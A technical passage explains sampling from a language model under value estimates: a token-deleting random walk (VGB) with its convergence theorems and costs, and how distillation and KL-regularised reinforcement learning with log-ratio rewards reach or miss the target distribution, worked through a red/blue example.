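A program with only one text can also revise its early choices if it is allowed to delete tokens. *Approximate counting, uniform generation and rapidly mixing Markov chains* (Sinclair and Jerrum, 1989) introduced a random walk of this kind, which draws solutions of, for example, a logical formula with roughly equal probability. Rohatgi and colleagues generalise this walk to language models as VGB, the sampler in their experiments that can delete tokens.

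At each step, the walk stays at the current prefix s with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves according to these weights:

- deleting the last token has weight V̂(s);
- adding token a has weight p(a|s)V̂(sa).

At the prompt it cannot delete anything, and at a finished text it can only delete. The weights for adding a token sum to B(s)V̂(s), so when the walk moves from an unfinished prefix after the prompt, it deletes with probability

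1/(1 + B(s)).

With consistent estimates, the walk is equally likely to add or delete a token. If the estimates fall after s, B(s) is small and the walk probably deletes the last token. At a dead end, where B(s) = 0, it always does. When the walk adds a token, it draws the token from q(a|s).

In the colour example with red overestimated, the walk moves from the prompt to red with probability 1/3 and to blue with probability 2/3, if we ignore steps where it stays put. From red, deleting has weight 0.2 and adding blue has weight 0.1, so the walk returns to the prompt with probability 2/3. From blue, both weights are 0.6, so the two moves are equally likely. In the long run, the walk divides its time as follows.

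| Position | Share of time |
|---|---|
| prompt | 27.3% |
| red | 13.6% |
| blue | 36.4% |
| red blue | 4.5% |
| blue red | 18.2% |

The walk divides its time between the two finished texts in the ratio 1 to 4, which is also their ratio under p*. This match holds for any positive intermediate estimates. The walk moves between a prefix s and its extension sa equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to the base probability of sa times V̂(sa). A finished text x is connected only to the prefix one token shorter, so its share of the time is proportional to p(x)V̂(x), which is proportional to p*(x) when the final check is exact. Intermediate estimates change only how much time the walk spends on unfinished texts and how quickly it settles into these shares.

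The walk has to run long enough. If the program stops at the first finished text, "red blue" has probability 1/4, which is closer to the correct 0.2 than the 1/3 from ordinary reweighting but still wrong. Rohatgi and colleagues stopped at the first finished text in their experiments to save time, which they acknowledge can bias the distribution. Their measured errors therefore don't show how accurate the full method can be.

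### What the walk guarantees and costs

Theorem 4.1 assumes that the final score is exact and that every intermediate estimate is right within a factor κ. The walk then takes a number of steps of order

T² κ⁴ ln(1/δ),

up to further logarithmic factors. It ends at a finished text with probability at least 1/(8κT), and given that it does, the total variation distance from p* is at most δ. Unlike the bounds for ordinary reweighting, this allows δ to be as small as we like with κ fixed. Poor estimates only make the walk slower, and going from κ = 1.1 to κ = 2 multiplies the number of steps by about 11.

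The proof bounds how slowly the walk can leave any part of the tree, where a part consists of a prefix and all the texts that continue it. With exact values, the connections at each later length have the same total weight as the single connection out of the part. There are at most T lengths, and errors in the estimates change this comparison by a factor of at most κ², so the walk leaves each part at a rate of at least 1/(4κ²T). A standard theorem then gives a number of steps proportional to the inverse square of this rate.

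Since most runs end at an unfinished prefix, the program may have to repeat the walk a number of times proportional to T, bringing the total to order T³ steps. Making the walk stay longer at finished texts reduces this to order T². Going below T² would probably take a different kind of algorithm, because even with perfect estimates the walk is equally likely to add or delete a token, and such a walk takes about T² moves to get T tokens away from the prompt. For 100 tokens, κ = 1.1 and δ = 0.1, the constants in the proof give an upper bound of roughly ten million steps for a single run, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a fast sampler.

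Each step also requires scoring all candidate tokens, or about C attempts with rejection sampling. The steps must run one after another. Sequential Monte Carlo can extend its N texts in parallel, so with enough hardware it needs only T rounds.

Theorem 4.2 replaces the factor κ with the weaker condition that each of the two average ratios is at most 1 + ε. It also allows an estimated final score. The number of steps is of order T⁵(1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴, and the guarantee is weaker. With probability at least 1 − δ, a text drawn from p* is too rare in the output by a factor of at most 48T(1 + ε)²/δ, which is about 58,000 for 100 tokens and ε = δ = 0.1. The theorem rules out an exponential loss of typical texts but doesn't show that the proportions are close to correct.

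Golowich and colleagues point out that their bound gives closeness in total variation under the same average condition, if C is also limited. The comparison favours their method, but it isn't entirely fair, because they assume an exact final score, which Theorem 4.2 does not require.

### Training a model on the estimates

This extra sampling takes a lot of compute, which is a reason to train a new model once and then sample from it directly. Training can use the estimates in two ways, with very different results. The comparison below is derived from the text identity, not taken from a paper.

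The simplest method is to copy q. At each prefix, the training loss compares the student's next-token distribution with q(a|s), and it is smallest when the two are equal. A perfect student therefore writes "red blue" with probability 1/3, just as q does. More training data or a larger student would not help, since the target itself is wrong. (Training on finished texts from q, each weighted by its product of B(s), would make p* the target instead.)

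The estimates can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Give each token the reward ln(V̂(sa)/V̂(s)), add the rewards over the full text, and subtract the KL divergence of the trained model π from the base model:

J(π) = E[Σ_t ln(V̂(s_{t+1})/V̂(s_t))] − KL(π‖p).

Every intermediate estimate is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is ln V̂(x) − ln V̂(s₀). The distribution proportional to p(x)V̂(x) maximizes J, and it equals p* if the final check is exact. Errors at intermediate prefixes do not affect this optimum.

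The cancellation happens only if the ratios are not renormalised. Renormalising them first changes the reward to ln(q(a|s)/p(a|s)), which subtracts ln B(s) at every step and makes q the optimum.

| Text | Base probability | Sum of raw log-ratios | Resulting optimum | Sum of renormalised log-ratios | Resulting optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red blue | 0.06 | 1.204 | 0.2 | 1.715 | 0.333 |
| blue red | 0.24 | 1.204 | 0.8 | 1.022 | 0.667 |

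The program must also use the same number for V̂(s) both times it appears. If it runs new rollouts for the denominator, the two estimates differ and their errors remain in the sum. A false zero is harmless here if the program replaces it with the same small positive number in both places, because that number cancels too.

At the end of a text, a floor is not harmless. The exact reward for an unacceptable text is minus infinity, and a program that uses ln c instead leaves such texts with a share of

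(1 − V0)c / (V0 + (1 − V0)c)

at the optimum. With c = 0.01, that is 2.3% for V0 = 0.3, but 50% for V0 = 0.01. Multiplying the KL penalty by β changes c to c^(1/β), so a smaller β reduces the share. For graded scores, β has to be 1, because any other value changes the proportions between the texts.

If training cuts the texts off after k tokens, the sum ends with ln V̂(s_k), and no later term cancels the error in that estimate. The optimum for the first k tokens is then p* multiplied by the error factor at s_k and rescaled. Its divergence from p* over these k tokens is at most (ln κ)²/2, since only one error factor is left. With k = 1 at every prefix, the optimum is q again. Discounting later rewards also leaves some error, because the two copies of each estimate then have different weights and don't fully cancel.

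Training also rarely reaches the optimum. Rohatgi and colleagues use a standard identity: when β is 1 and the final score is exact, the shortfall from the maximum of J equals KL(π‖p*). A shortfall of 0.02 nats therefore guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.1 between π and p*. But a model that never writes "red blue" has a shortfall of only 0.22 nats, and if it never samples that text during training, it gets no reward that could raise the text's probability. The intermediate estimates can still matter during training, since they influence which texts the model samples before it has learned how they end.
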